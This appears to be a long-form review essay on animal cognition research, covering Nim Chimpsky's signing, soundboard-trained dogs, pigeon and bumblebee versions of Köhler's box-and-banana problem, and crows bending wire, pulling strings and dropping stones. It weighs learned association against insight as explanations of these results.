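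Herbert Terrace's team at Columbia University did record the order of signs. They raised a chimpanzee called Nim from the age of two weeks among people who signed to him, and he learned 125 signs. His teachers logged more than 19,000 combinations of two or more signs, and at first these looked grammatical. Nim put "more" before another sign 974 times and after one only 124 times. If he just had a habit of making some signs first and others second, the team could have predicted how often he made each pair by multiplying how often its first sign came first by how often its second sign came second. These predictions had almost no correlation with how often he made the pairs (0.0036), so simple habits of position could not explain his two-sign combinations.

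Nim's longer combinations looked less like language. As children learn to talk, their sentences get longer and carry more information. Over 19 months, while Nim's vocabulary grew from 42 signs to 125, the average length of what he signed stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs. When he extended "play me", he usually signed "play me Nim", which added no information. His longest string had 16 signs, but only five different ones: "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you".

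The team then analysed three and a half hours of videotape from nine sessions, looking at the teachers' behaviour as well as Nim's. Of Nim's utterances, 87 per cent followed a teacher's without a clear pause, compared with 69 per cent for children at a similar stage. In 39 per cent of these replies, Nim repeated some or all of the teacher's signs and added nothing. The children did this in 18 per cent of theirs, and the figure fell to 2 per cent as their language developed. Nim repeated part of what the teacher had signed and added something new only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the children.

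He also interrupted his teachers. In 71 per cent of the utterances the team checked, he and the teacher were signing at the same time, usually because he had started before the teacher finished. Researchers who had filmed young children reported almost no interruptions, although few of these researchers had measured them.

Even photographs the team had taken to illustrate Nim's abilities showed some of the prompting. In one series he signs "me hug cat", but his teacher is signing "you" as he signs "me", and "who?" as he signs "cat". Neither the teachers nor the fluent signers who watched him had realised how much he depended on such prompts.

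Copying does not account for everything Nim signed, since a little over half of his replies contained none of the signs the teacher had just used. But those replies could still have been learned ways of asking for something. Terrace and colleagues concluded that apes used their signs mainly to get rewards when people required them to sign, and much less to identify things or pass on information. They compared apes that had learned to request food using strings of plastic or keyboard symbols to pigeons that had learned to peck four colours in a fixed order. Labelling the colours "please", "machine", "give" and "grain" would not make the pigeons' sequence a sentence.

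### Was Nim a fair test?

People who had worked with other signing apes disputed that Nim had shown the limits of chimpanzees' abilities. *Animal & Human Language* lists Fouts among the critics who blamed something other than the animals' abilities. Critics often object that Nim's training was unusual, and his own team's notes partly support this. In less than four years he had 60 temporary volunteer teachers, many of them not fluent in signing. He became increasingly upset when teachers left, and new ones struggled to hold his attention. Much of his teaching took place in a special classroom. A child brought up under these conditions might also talk less well.

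Terrace and colleagues answered that Nim signed in much the same way at home as in the classroom, and that films of other apes showed the same dependence on teachers. In one film by the Gardners, each of Washoe's 35 combinations followed a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. One was the celebrated "baby in my drink", which she signed about a doll in a cup. The teacher had just drilled her on similar phrases, and had pointed to the doll and then to the cup, in the order an English speaker would name them.

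These films are much weaker evidence than the tapes of Nim, because they are short and some of the scenes are drills, which are unlikely to show spontaneous conversation. The objection about training is therefore a good reason not to judge all chimpanzees by Nim. It gives less support to the claim that apes had already produced sentences, because that claim needed full recordings showing that the teachers had not supplied the signs or their order.

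Terrace later came to think that grammar was the wrong place to start. *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language and Only Humans Can* (Terrace, 2019) emphasised naming, since nobody can build sentences without words. On this view, one should first ask whether an animal's sign is a word or only an action that gets results.

### Dogs that press buttons

The same question now arises with pet dogs. Thousands of owners have bought boards of buttons that play recorded words such as "outside" and "play". An owner typically presses a button, does what the word describes, and repeats this until the dog presses one too. The owner then responds in the same way, even if the dog pressed the button by accident. This procedure is well suited to operant conditioning, and an owner watching closely could easily cue the dog as well.

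Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024), in *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?*, removed those cues while testing 30 dogs at home. One researcher covered the buttons with coloured stickers. A second pressed the button she was told to press, without knowing which colour hid which word. Music in her headphones drowned out the recording. The owner sat in the room wearing a sleep mask and headphones. Assistants then scored the dog's behaviour from video edited to hide the people and the button press. In another 29 homes, owners ran the tests themselves, wearing mirrored sunglasses and ignoring the dog for a minute after pressing a button or speaking a word. These tests were not blind, because the owners knew which word they had used.

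Across both groups, the odds that a dog's behaviour was directed at a toy were about seven times higher after "play" than the average for the three words. The odds that a dog went to or looked at the door were similarly higher after "outside". The researchers found no clear effect for food words, perhaps because the dogs were full or did not expect a meal at that hour. At least one author was affiliated with FluentPet, which sells the buttons, but the team had registered its analyses in advance. The blind tests make it hard to argue that these dogs were just responding to cues from their owners, as Hans had responded to his questioners.

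It is less clear what the dogs had learned to recognise. Higaki, Faragó and colleagues (2025), in *Sound quality impacts dogs' ability to recognize and respond to playback words*, noted that the buttons had stayed in their usual places, so a dog could have learned that a press in one corner meant a walk. They tested 17 other dogs already trained by their owners to perform three actions on spoken command. The dogs were nearly perfect when their owners spoke, worse when a loudspeaker played the owner's voice, and worst by far when a button played it. The buttons lost much of the low-frequency sound that dogs use to recognise voices.

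Bastos and colleagues found no difference between dogs' responses to spoken and button-pressed words, which counts against the idea that the dogs had learned only the buttons' positions. But the researchers acknowledged that a dog might learn the spoken word and the button separately. The dogs in the later experiment had learned their commands from a live voice, so their failure does not show that a dog can't learn what a button's own sound predicts.

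It is harder to tell whether dogs use the buttons to communicate. Bastos, Houghton and colleagues (2024), in *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations*, analysed nearly 195,000 button-pressing events that owners had logged for 152 dogs. The dogs did not simply press whatever their owners pressed, and some pairs, such as food and play, occurred more often than expected by chance. This is reasonable evidence against random pressing or simple copying. But the analysis ignored the order of the buttons, so it can't reveal grammar, and owners may have selectively logged the presses that interested them. Nim's teachers also kept careful logs, but videotapes changed the conclusion. The dog researchers have started collecting continuous recordings from some homes.

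Even a perfect recording would not rule out learned association. Once Pfungst removed the questioner's cues, Hans had almost nothing left to guide his answers. The dogs could still respond to "play" and "outside" when researchers removed their owners' cues, but they had a history of hearing those words just before a game or an open door. A dog can go to the door because it has learned that the door opens after the sound "outside", without treating the word as the name of a place.

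## The box and the banana: chimpanzees, pigeons and bumblebees

Past rewards can explain why a dog goes to the door at the word "outside", but they seem a poorer explanation when an animal solves a problem it has never met. The best-known example comes from Wolfgang Köhler, the critic of Thorndike's puzzle boxes, who published his observations of chimpanzees in 1917. *'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984) summarises the scene. Köhler fixed a banana out of reach near the corner of a room and left a small crate on the floor, about 2.5 metres from the spot beneath the banana. All six chimpanzees in the room jumped for the banana and failed. One of them paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate to half a metre from that spot and, "springing upwards with all his force, tore down the banana".

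Köhler attributed such solutions to insight, which means solving a new problem suddenly, without trial and error, by seeing how its parts relate. As evidence, he noted that the chimpanzees began the solution abruptly, sometimes after going quiet, and completed it without a break. Thorndike's cats, by contrast, had improved unevenly over many trials. Köhler's chimpanzees could also see every part of the problem, while the cats in some of Thorndike's boxes could not.

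However, as Cook and Fowler (2013) point out in *"Insight" in pigeons*, little was known about what these chimpanzees had done with boxes before. Herbert Birch reported in 1945 that chimpanzees' success at getting food with a stick depended on whether they had played with sticks earlier. If the same is true of boxes, Köhler's chimpanzee may have already learned much of what it needed to solve the problem.

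Birch's result doesn't rule out insight, though. An animal can hardly see that a crate could be used as a step unless it knows that crates move and bear weight, and play is one way to learn this. Playing with a stick is also different from being fed for using one. To measure what past learning contributes, a researcher needs an animal whose relevant experience has been recorded from the beginning.

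### Pigeons that learned the parts separately

Epstein's team at Harvard University chose pigeons because these birds do not normally push objects towards a target or climb on one object to reach another. If the birds could do either, it would be because the researchers had taught them. The team used eleven birds and gave only some of them the full training.

In the full training, a bird learned to push a cardboard box, 8 centimetres high, towards a green spot at the foot of the wall. The researchers first rewarded any push, then pecks at the spot, then pushes towards it while a thin wire limited the box's movement. Finally they removed the wire and gradually increased the distance. They put the spot in a new place each time. When the spot was absent, they gave no food for pushing, until the bird stopped pushing in its absence. The training took eight weeks with one bird, one with another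 and four with a third.

Over the same period, the bird learned to climb onto the box, now fixed in place, and peck a small imitation banana hanging above it. The researchers also left the bird alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping and flying at the banana. They never rewarded the bird for pushing the box when the banana was there.

For the test, the experimenters hung the banana 41 centimetres above the floor near the edge of the chamber, put the box elsewhere and omitted the green spot. The first three pigeons behaved very similarly. Each stretched towards the banana, turned about beneath it, and looked back and forth between banana and box, as if confused. Then, rather suddenly, it began pushing the box towards the banana, watching the banana and correcting its course. It stopped in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. Cook and Fowler report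 that all three birds took under two minutes.

A fourth bird took 24 minutes, but the researchers had lit its chamber with 1,000 watts for filming. It solved the problem in just under four minutes once they turned the lights down. The other seven birds had each missed part of the training.

| Birds | Missing from the training | Result |
|---:|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing | All reached the banana |
| 1 | Learning not to jump or fly at the banana | Jumped and flew for several minutes, then solved the problem after about 7 minutes |
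| 2 | Climbing | Failed even with the box already under the banana |
| 2 | Pushing | Never pushed the box |
| 2 | Pushing towards a target | Pushed the box about aimlessly; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |

The pigeons that pushed the box aimlessly are especially informative. They could push, climb and peck, but nobody had taught them to push the box towards anything, and they rarely looked up from it. A bird that understood how the box could help should have been able to aim it. The other failures are less informative because they are all compatible with insight. For example, a pigeon that has never climbed on a box may not know that it can.

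### The step nobody could explain

Epstein and colleagues proposed a moment-by-moment explanation of a successful performance that did not rely on insight. At first the bird sees both the banana and the box, and each prompts a different learned act. These acts compete, so the bird turns back and forth and looks puzzled. It soon stops stretching towards the banana, because it has recently learned that this brings no food when the banana is out of reach. As it attends more to the box, it comes to face the box squarely. This view resembles what it saw when pushing brought food, so it pushes. Eventually the box is under the banana, and the bird climbs and pecks, as that sight has always prompted it to do. This last step is a form of chaining in which the bird's own pushing happens to create the situation that prompts the next act.

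The account does not explain why the bird pushes the box *towards the banana*, which Epstein and colleagues admitted was "unclear and still under investigation". The omission is serious because the direction of the pushing is what makes the performance look intelligent. The training makes the pushing more puzzling, since the birds had learned not to push when the green spot was absent.

They suggested that the birds treated the banana like the green spot because both had played a similar part in getting food, although they looked nothing alike. In support, they described pigeons that had learned to push the box towards the spot but had not been trained to peck the banana. In the test, these birds did not push the box towards the banana until they had learned to peck it. A second suggestion, from the psychologist Neal Miller, was that the bird's tendency to peck the banana added to its tendency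 to push, which strengthened pushes towards the banana.

The pecking result shows that the banana had to matter to the bird before the bird would push anything towards it. Almost any theory would predict that, including one on which the bird wanted something to stand on. The result is still useful because it shows that a history of reward with the banana helped produce the solution.

Epstein and colleagues argued that their pigeons met Köhler's criteria because the solutions were sudden, direct and continuous. People who watched the tapes readily credited the birds with human thoughts and emotions.

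If the operant account is even roughly right, a sudden and smooth solution is weak evidence of insight, because an animal can combine separately learned acts just as suddenly and smoothly the first time it needs them together. This does not establish whether Köhler's chimpanzee solved its problem that way. Epstein and colleagues said only that they might have an explanation of what chimpanzees and children do, given that both have probably had similar experiences.

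### A second, useless box

Cook and Fowler recognised that the pigeons' behaviour was still compatible with understanding and set out to test for it at Tufts University. First they had to replicate the original result. They trained two pigeons to push a wooden box to a black dot and, separately, to stand on the box and peck a banana.

One of them, bird 2B, failed its first test. For 20 minutes it pushed the box over nearly the whole arena, often close to the banana, without climbing up to peck. Cook and Fowler reread the 1984 paper and found that they had left out the step of extinguishing pushing when the dot was absent. They had also fed the bird the instant the box touched the dot, so it had probably learned to keep pushing until food arrived, rather than to aim for the dot or stop there.

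They added periods without the dot, when pushing the box earned no food, and a two-second delay between the box reaching the dot and the food arriving. After six such sessions, bird 2B pushed the box to the dot and stopped, apparently waiting. It then solved the banana problem in 128 seconds, and every push took the box closer to the banana. The second pigeon, 1A, had the improved training before its first test and succeeded in 166 seconds.

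This episode supports the operant account, because a small change in what earned food turned aimless pushing into something that looked like a plan. It also shows how easily a researcher could misjudge an animal on a single test, since bird 2B would have seemed incapable of solving the problem if judged only on the first.

A further test gave a more ambiguous result. Both birds learned to stand on a red box fixed to the floor, but nobody taught them to move it. When Cook and Fowler placed it away from the banana, each bird pushed it on first contact, and both reached the banana, after 470 and 586 seconds. The birds may have had some general idea of what a box was for, or the pushing habit may have carried over from the wooden box, which was the same size and shape.

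To separate these possibilities, Cook and Fowler designed a transfer test, a changed version of a task in which the old habit fails but understanding would succeed. They made two blue boxes of the same size. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel sticking up from the middle and blunt metal prongs around the edge, like those used to keep pigeons off buildings. Bird 1A and a new bird, 3L, earned food for pushing either box to the dot, and they moved the two about equally well. They learned to stand only on boxes of other colours. The rewards therefore gave them no reason to prefer either blue box, but only the flat one could help them reach the banana.

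| Bird and test | Usable box moved | Useless box moved | Time to reach the banana |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1A, first two-box test | 108 cm | 138 cm | Never |
| 1A, second two-box test | 335 cm | 237 cm | Never |
| 3L, first two-box test | 597 cm | Pushed aside early | 214 s |
| 3L, second two-box test | 183 cm | 302 cm | 262 s |
| 3L, usable box alone | 45 cm | Absent | 24 s |
| 3L, third two-box test | 103 cm | 64 cm | 57 s |

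Bird 1A, which had solved the problem with one box, divided its efforts between the two and never reached the banana. Bird 3L reached it every time, and in its first test it worked almost entirely with the usable box. By the standard the researchers had set beforehand, that test would have counted as evidence of understanding. But the bird had knocked the useless box to the outside of the arena early on, which may be why it neglected that box. It also pushed the usable box nearly six metres, and only 53 per cent of those movements brought the box closer to the banana, compared with 92 per cent when the usable box was the only one present. In the second test the bird spent most of the first two minutes on the useless box.

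Cook and Fowler also checked that bird 3L could tell the boxes apart. When they rewarded the bird only for moving the useless box to the dot, it learned to do so within a session.

The results come from only two birds. A third barely touched either box, and nobody had confirmed that it could solve the one-box problem. The test also didn't quite measure what the researchers wanted to know, because a pigeon might understand that a box under the banana would help it but not that a funnel makes a box useless, especially as it had never stood on either blue box. Cook and Fowler thought a pigeon could surely learn the difference if they trained it to stand on the flat blue box. But past rewards could then explain its choice, and the test would no longer distinguish between the explanations.

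Even so, the birds' pushing became undirected when the second box appeared. This would be expected if the sight of a pushable box prompted them to push, because there were now two such prompts. A bird looking for something to stand on should have had much less trouble.

### A flower on the ceiling

In June 2026 Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues in Finland reported in *Science* that bumblebees could solve a version of Köhler's problem. Prisco's CNN report, *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, describes an arena about 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high. A bee inside had too little room to fly but could not touch the ceiling from the floor. The floor had four pits, each big enough for a small foam ball, and an artificial blue flower was on the ceiling above one of them. To reach the flower, the bee had to roll the ball into the pit below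 it and climb on top.

The researchers compared three groups of bees with different prior experience. Bees in one group had fed from the blue flower on the floor with the ball nearby, and then had to push the ball off the flower to reach the sugar. A second group knew the flower but not the ball, and a third knew neither. According to Prisco, about 75 per cent of the bees with the full experience solved the ceiling problem, and the other groups did not solve it.

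News reports differ on which test produced the count of 16 successes among 22 bees. Kovac (2026), in *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, gives it as the general result. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* attributes it to a later test with a barrier, and gives a success rate of nearly 75 per cent for the basic test. Bhambore told Kovac that a few of the bees that failed had found another way to the food, hanging from the ceiling and trying to drink without using the ball.

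The bees could not have learned the solution gradually during testing. *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), which the team published with the study, specifies one test of up to 15 minutes for each bee. The effect of reward must therefore have come mostly from the earlier training.

### Had anyone trained the bees to move the ball?

In the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore says that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". That is hard to reconcile with the second stage of their preparation, in which moving a ball beside a blue flower uncovered food. The food reinforced moving the ball, whatever the researchers intended. The announcement's narrower claim, that nobody trained the bees to move the ball *underneath* the flower, fits the procedure.

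The narrower claim still matters because repeating the rewarded act would not have been enough to solve the test. In training, a bee got food by pushing the ball away from the flower, but in the test it had to bring the ball to the flower and climb on it. Loukola told Prisco that bees could learn the uncovering task without understanding anything about it, but that the ceiling task required them to have a goal and to "kind of understand the physics".

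The closest comparison with pigeons is an experiment by M. C. Luciano, which Cook and Fowler describe. Two pigeons that had learned to push a box away from a goal later failed the banana problem. Luciano's control birds failed too, so the result does not clearly show that the bees did something more than pigeons could.

Bees also need less teaching than pigeons. In NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026), Loukola says that bumblebees "love rolling balls". *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* notes that in earlier experiments some inexperienced bees rolled balls without being shown how by another bee. Loukola called the bees in his own study "truly naive". They were naive about the solution, and because they had lived short lives in the laboratory, their history is much better known than that of Köhler's chimpanzees.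 But they were already inclined to roll balls and had recently been rewarded for it.

Operant learning could therefore explain the basic test. On this account, the blue flower attracts the bee because blue has been paired with sugar. The bee can't reach the flower, so it tries other things, including moving the ball, which has also led to sugar. Eventually the ball drops into the pit under the flower, and a bee that climbs over it can reach the flower.

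Chance could account for much of the bees' success. Suppose a bee moves the ball at random among four pits and climbs on it each time. It has a 25 per cent chance of success on each move. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68 per cent, after four moves and about 76 per cent after five. This is only an illustration, since real bees might not climb on the ball every time or keep moving it. But it shows why a success rate of 75 per cent over several minutes can't establish that the bees knew where to put the ball.

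Bhambore said that successful bees moved in a more directed way than the others. That difference could arise without a goal, because a ball that happens to go straight to the right pit also looks well directed, and its bee counts as successful. Bhambore also told Prisco that the bees succeeded without any trial and error, but Loukola told NPR that some "needed more time and made more errors" before they succeeded.

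The comparison groups don't settle the question either. Loukola explained that bees need some experience of the ball to overcome their fear of new objects, and experience of the flower to take an interest in it. A bee without this preparation might fail because it was frightened or uninterested. A more informative group would have fed from the flower and grown used to the ball, but never got food by moving it. If those bees did as well as the fully prepared ones, reward for moving the ball could hardly explain their success.

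### When the flower was out of sight

Loukola himself raised the possibility that the bees were just playing and had succeeded by chance. Less obviously, since blue had become rewarding through its link with sugar, a bee might find it rewarding to see the flower get closer as it rolled the ball. A series of these small rewards could guide the bee and the ball to the right place, even if the bee had no plan for the ball.

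The later experiments made this kind of steering much harder. In one, a barrier hid the flower from the ball's starting point. Smithsonian magazine describes bees finding the flower, moving the ball through a small opening and rolling it into the pit below. In another, the bees had to get the ball past three barriers, and the researchers tested some bees with no flower in the arena. This comparison matters because bees that like rolling balls might sometimes reach the last compartment anyway. NPR reports that about 80 per cent of a new group succeeded when barriers hid the flower.

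In the most demanding version, the bees had to move the ball into whichever of two compartments held the flower. A bee first had a chance to see where the flower was, but in the test it could not see the flower from the ball's starting point. A bee that chose at random would be right half the time. Each bee could inspect both compartments before moving the ball, and the researchers recorded where it looked last, so it may have had to remember the flower's location only for the walk back.

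Bhambore and colleagues report that bees still succeeded when they could not see the flower at the start or while moving the ball. They conclude that the bees were pursuing a goal rather than following associations driven by what they could see from moment to moment.

This goes beyond what Epstein's pigeons did, because the pigeons watched the banana as they pushed the box. If a bee reliably takes the ball to a flower it can't see, it must remember something about where the flower is. That rules out the simplest kind of steering by sight, but not every explanation based on reward. A bee might head back to the correct compartment because it expects sugar there, and roll a ball along the way only because it tends to roll balls, without having a reason to take the ball there. This explanation would be harder to defend if the bee visited the flower, left it, and came back for the ball.

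An animal can also be "goal-directed" in this sense without understanding why its action works. The rats that cut back on whichever action had earned a poisoned food were goal-directed, but they need not have known how a lever worked. Similarly, a bee could expect that moving the ball to a certain place will lead to sugar without understanding that the ball's height matters.

### What other scientists made of it

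The scientists whom reporters asked for comment responded favourably, but they did not all credit the bees with the same abilities. James Nieh, who studies bees at the University of California San Diego, told Prisco that bees do not normally move objects to make platforms. He thought the experiment showed that they can remember a hidden location and move an object in relation to it, which is close to what the researchers measured.

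Lars Chittka, of Queen Mary University of London, went further. He thought the bees' performance even more impressive than that of Köhler's chimpanzees, because in some of the tests the bees could not see their target when they started. He compared them to a person who notices a dead light bulb and fetches a ladder from another room, and said that this requires some understanding of the task. The comparison suits the hidden-flower test, but a person would normally reject a ladder with no rungs, and nobody had yet tested whether the bees would likewise reject an object they could not use.

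Cat Hobaiter, a primatologist at the University of St Andrews, told NPR that the study did a good job of replicating similar experiments on other animals. But those experiments have the same weakness if they rely mainly on an animal's success with a single suitable object. Cook and Fowler's pigeons also succeeded with a single box, but when they had two boxes, they spent much of their effort on the useless one.

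Smithsonian magazine reports that Bhambore's team hopes to run a test of this kind with bees, to find out whether they can choose an object that will do the job over others that won't. In a design based on the pigeon experiments, the bees would need equal rewards for moving a usable object and a useless one, and no experience of climbing on either. The researchers would also have to show that bees can tell the two objects apart, and place both objects at the same distance from the flower. If most bees then took the usable object on their first attempt, neither a habit of moving balls nor a memory of the flower's location could easily explain the choice.

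The test would also need to control for the objects' appearance. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* reports that bees with experience of pulling strings preferred connected strings to broken ones, but concludes that they were matching what they saw to a familiar image. A bee that had always fed beside a round white ball might likewise choose whatever looked most like it. A fairer test would make the useless object look more familiar than the usable one. The useless object could be a white ball too small to raise the bee to the flower, and the usable one a block of a shape and colour the bee had never seen near sugar.

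## Crows that bend wire, pull strings and drop stones in water

In 2002 a captive crow called Betty seemed to make the tool she needed. She was a New Caledonian crow, a species from the South Pacific that uses sticks and strips of leaf to get food out of holes. At Oxford, Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik had put a small bucket of food at the bottom of an upright tube and provided wire for lifting it out. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* recounts that Betty's mate flew off with the right tool, and that she then bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and lifted the bucket with it. When the researchers later gave her only straight wire, she bent it and got the food in nine trials out of ten.

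The first hook matters most because the food that followed it could have maintained the habit from then on, but nobody knew of an earlier occasion when bending something had brought Betty food. When other researchers gave children the same task, those up to the age of five failed, and most children did not succeed until they were eight. Betty became a textbook example of an animal inventing a tool.

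### What wild crows do with twigs

Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) offered another explanation in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*. They let 18 wild-caught crows make tools in field aviaries, with food in holes drilled into logs. The crows made 85 hooked sticks, and ten of the birds bent the shafts of some or all of theirs.

*Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows* reports that a crow usually makes a hook by choosing a forked stem, removing the wood above and below the fork, and carving what is left. Bending only curves the shaft, perhaps to bring the hook into the middle of the bird's view. Most often the crow held the stick under a foot and pulled or twisted it with its bill. One bird pressed its tools against hard surfaces, and another wedged its tools upright in a hole and pulled the shaft sideways, as Betty had done with her wire.

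The stems are springy, so a crow has to bend them much further than the curve they keep. The same vigorous pull on soft wire would leave a sharp bend, whether or not the crow was trying to make a hook. Betty also had to put the bent end down the tube, but other crows do this readily. When eight wild-caught crows got sticks that were straight at one end and slightly curved at the other, all of them immediately probed with the curved end. Betty was caught in the wild as a young bird, so she may already have had the whole routine by then.

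If the routine is inherited, it differs from acts learned through reward and from acts based on insight. A learned act should start out rare and become common as it is rewarded, and an act based on insight should appear only when it would help solve the problem. An inherited habit comes from natural selection in earlier generations, so the animal can perform it well the first time without knowing what it is for. The animal may also perform it where it is useless, as pigeons did when they circled away from a feeder to look for seeds where there were none.

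Ruling out past reward therefore does not by itself show insight. Rutz and colleagues suggested giving Betty wire in a task she could solve without bending it, a simple control that the Oxford experiment lacked. If she had bent the wire anyway, habit would have been the better explanation.

Their fieldwork shows that bending is normal for the species, but not that it is inborn. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review of animal tool use, notes that New Caledonian crows seem to use simple sticks everywhere but may need to learn how to make some of their other tools. Some populations cut stepped tools from pandanus leaves. Captive adults that had never made these tools did not make them when given the leaves, although they were already skilled with sticks. Young crows watch their parents closely and take a year or more to make stepped tools as well as adults do. Bending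 could resemble either stick use or the making of stepped tools. If Betty had learned it in the wild, reward and copying might both have played a part.

Some of Betty's later behaviour is harder to attribute to a fixed routine. In a follow-up experiment, Weir and Kacelnik gave her strips of aluminium, and she developed new ways of bending them. She made straight strips more curved and U-shaped strips less curved. A crow that simply bends whatever it holds should not straighten a bent strip. But she improved over many trials, so reward may have taught her. Rutz and colleagues argued that her famous performance could be explained without any understanding of the task, but they did not rule out that she had some.

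They thought rooks provided better evidence. Rooks, also members of the crow family, have never been seen using tools to find food in the wild, even though they live around people and researchers have studied them extensively. In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery reported that captive rooks had bent straight wire into hooks to lift a bucket. A tool-bending habit is much less likely in a species that does not normally use tools, although Rutz and colleagues noted that rooks might bend twigs when they build nests. Earlier in the same series of experiments, the rooks had learned to drop stones down a tube to collapse a platform and release food, so they were used to getting food by putting objects into tubes. Of the hook-making reports, this one is the hardest to explain as an inherited habit, but earlier rewards may still have helped the rooks.

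### Pulling up meat on a string

The argument about string pulling is over what a bird learns in the few seconds it spends solving the problem, whereas with Betty it was over what she might have known beforehand. Meat hangs on a string from a perch, too far down for the bird to reach. The bird has to pull up a length of string, step on it to stop it slipping back, and repeat this until it can reach the meat. Some crows and parrots do this almost at once, without being taught, and some researchers have concluded that the birds first imagine the result.

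Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, proposed an operant explanation. A curious bird tugs the string and sees the meat rise. The sight of food coming closer has regularly preceded eating, so it acts as conditioned reinforcement. Stepping on the string keeps the meat close, which rewards the step. The bird can therefore get several rewards before it eats anything, and these could build the sequence within a single trial. Thorndike's cats had no such intermediate rewards, because moving a loop partway did not bring the fish closer.

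If this explanation is right, hiding the movement of the meat should disrupt the pulling, but a bird that had worked out what pulling does should be able to keep pulling. The researchers tested 12 wild-caught crows in three groups of four. The first group started with the ordinary version, with 40 centimetres of string. Three of the four got the meat on their first trial, and two of those did nothing to the string except pull it and step on it. After their first successful pull and step, the four crows followed 96.5 per cent of their pulls with a step.

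The same birds then had to pull the string up through a hole 3 centimetres wide in a sheet of plywood. They could see the meat only by looking straight down the hole, which made it hard to judge whether the meat was getting closer. They now stepped on the string after only 55.7 per cent of pulls and made ten times as many errors as before. On average they got the meat in five to six of their ten trials.

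The errors are more informative than the overall decline. The most common error was to pull the string, step on it correctly, and then stop. A crow that knew why it was pulling might still fumble when it couldn't see what it was doing, but it would have had no obvious reason to give up after its first success. Crows made errors in about 9 per cent of their attempts to pull and step when they had just looked down the hole, compared with 63 per cent when they had not.

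None of these comparisons within the group reached the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and with four birds none could have. If the plywood made no difference, each bird would be equally likely to get better or worse, so the probability of all four getting worse would be (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625. The change was still large and consistent enough to be persuasive, but the result needed repeating.

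The other two groups had never pulled up a string for food. Four crows began with the plywood, and only one of them got the meat. She first succeeded on her fifth trial, after 40 pulls, and improved gradually. Another pulled the string 188 times and never stepped on it. The last four had the plywood and a mirror that showed the meat from the side. Two succeeded, about as efficiently as the experienced crows. The operant explanation predicts this, but two birds are a very small sample, and one of them succeeded twice with its back to the mirror.

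A later experiment tested whether crows understand that the string has to be attached to the meat. The Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks* (2012) describes two ropes, each leading to a piece of meat, one with a visible 10-centimetre gap. The connected rope was slack, so the first pulls did not move the meat. Taylor, Knaebe and Gray, in *An end to insight?*, report that no crow significantly preferred the connected rope and only one ever got the food. People given the same task succeeded. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* describes a similar failure in the kea, a New Zealand parrot known for solving mechanical problems.

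The crows in the 2010 experiment also had trouble when two strings crossed, so that the string tied directly above the meat led to a stone. When the strings hung straight down, they chose the one attached to the meat in about 91 per cent of trials. When the strings crossed, they chose correctly in 44 per cent of trials if both strings were white and 55 per cent if one was blue. They were right in only 32.5 per cent when the crossed strings had different patterns, because they tended to pull whichever string was tied above the meat. These results suggest that the crows were using the string's position rather than its connection to the food.

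The operant explanation must also account for why other birds do so badly. Goldfinches, siskins, greenfinches and canaries can learn from reward, and goldfinches and siskins use their feet to hold food. Yet only 6 per cent of goldfinches and 35 per cent of siskins solved the problem within an hour. Taylor and colleagues suggested that crows and parrots notice sooner which movements help because they have larger brain areas for linking what they see with what they do. This is plausible, but they proposed it to fit differences that were already known. On this view, crows are unusually good at learning from immediate results, which is a form of intelligence even if it involves no planning.

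### Stones in the water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. Bird and Emery turned this into an experiment in 2009, giving rooks a pile of ten stones and a clear tube of water with a worm floating out of reach. The rooks dropped in one to seven stones, depending on the starting water level, and took the worm. Over further trials they came to prefer large stones to small ones, and a tube of water to a tube of sawdust, where dropping stones did not bring the worm closer.

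Other teams repeated the tests with New Caledonian crows and Eurasian jays. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (2011), Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues found that crows did not use stones spontaneously but quickly learned to. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (2014), Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues reported that crows preferred dropping objects into water rather than sand, and preferred sinking objects to floating ones and solid objects to hollow ones. They concluded that the crows had a "sophisticated, but incomplete" understanding of displacement.

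In the U-tube test, the worm floated in a tube too narrow to take a stone, with a wider tube on either side. One wide tube joined the narrow one beneath a cover, so stones dropped into it raised the worm. The other was not joined to anything. A bird could learn from its rewards which tube worked, and a coloured marking on the tube made this easier. But because the join was hidden, the worm seemed to rise for no physical reason. Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm*, collected the results of five articles and counted birds as successful if the original researchers had done so.

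| Choice | Successful birds |
|---|---:|
| Water or sand (or a similar dry material) | 18 of 22 |
| Sinking or floating objects | 18 of 18 |
| Solid or hollow objects | 11 of 11 |
| Narrow or wide tube, same water level | 4 of 11 |
| U-tube, join hidden | 1 of 12 |
| U-tube, join visible | 0 of 5 |

The failures with the hidden join can be taken as evidence for understanding, because birds that simply repeat whatever brings food closer should learn the U-tube, where the worm also rises after each correct stone. Logan, Harvey and colleagues (2015) accordingly suggest in *Western scrub-jays do not appear to attend to functionality* that birds might rely partly on causal cues. But animals often find it harder to learn about a result that appears away from where they acted, and in the U-tube the stone goes into one tube while the worm moves in another. A bird that had failed only because the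 effect looked impossible should also have done better in the version with a visible join, and none of the five did.

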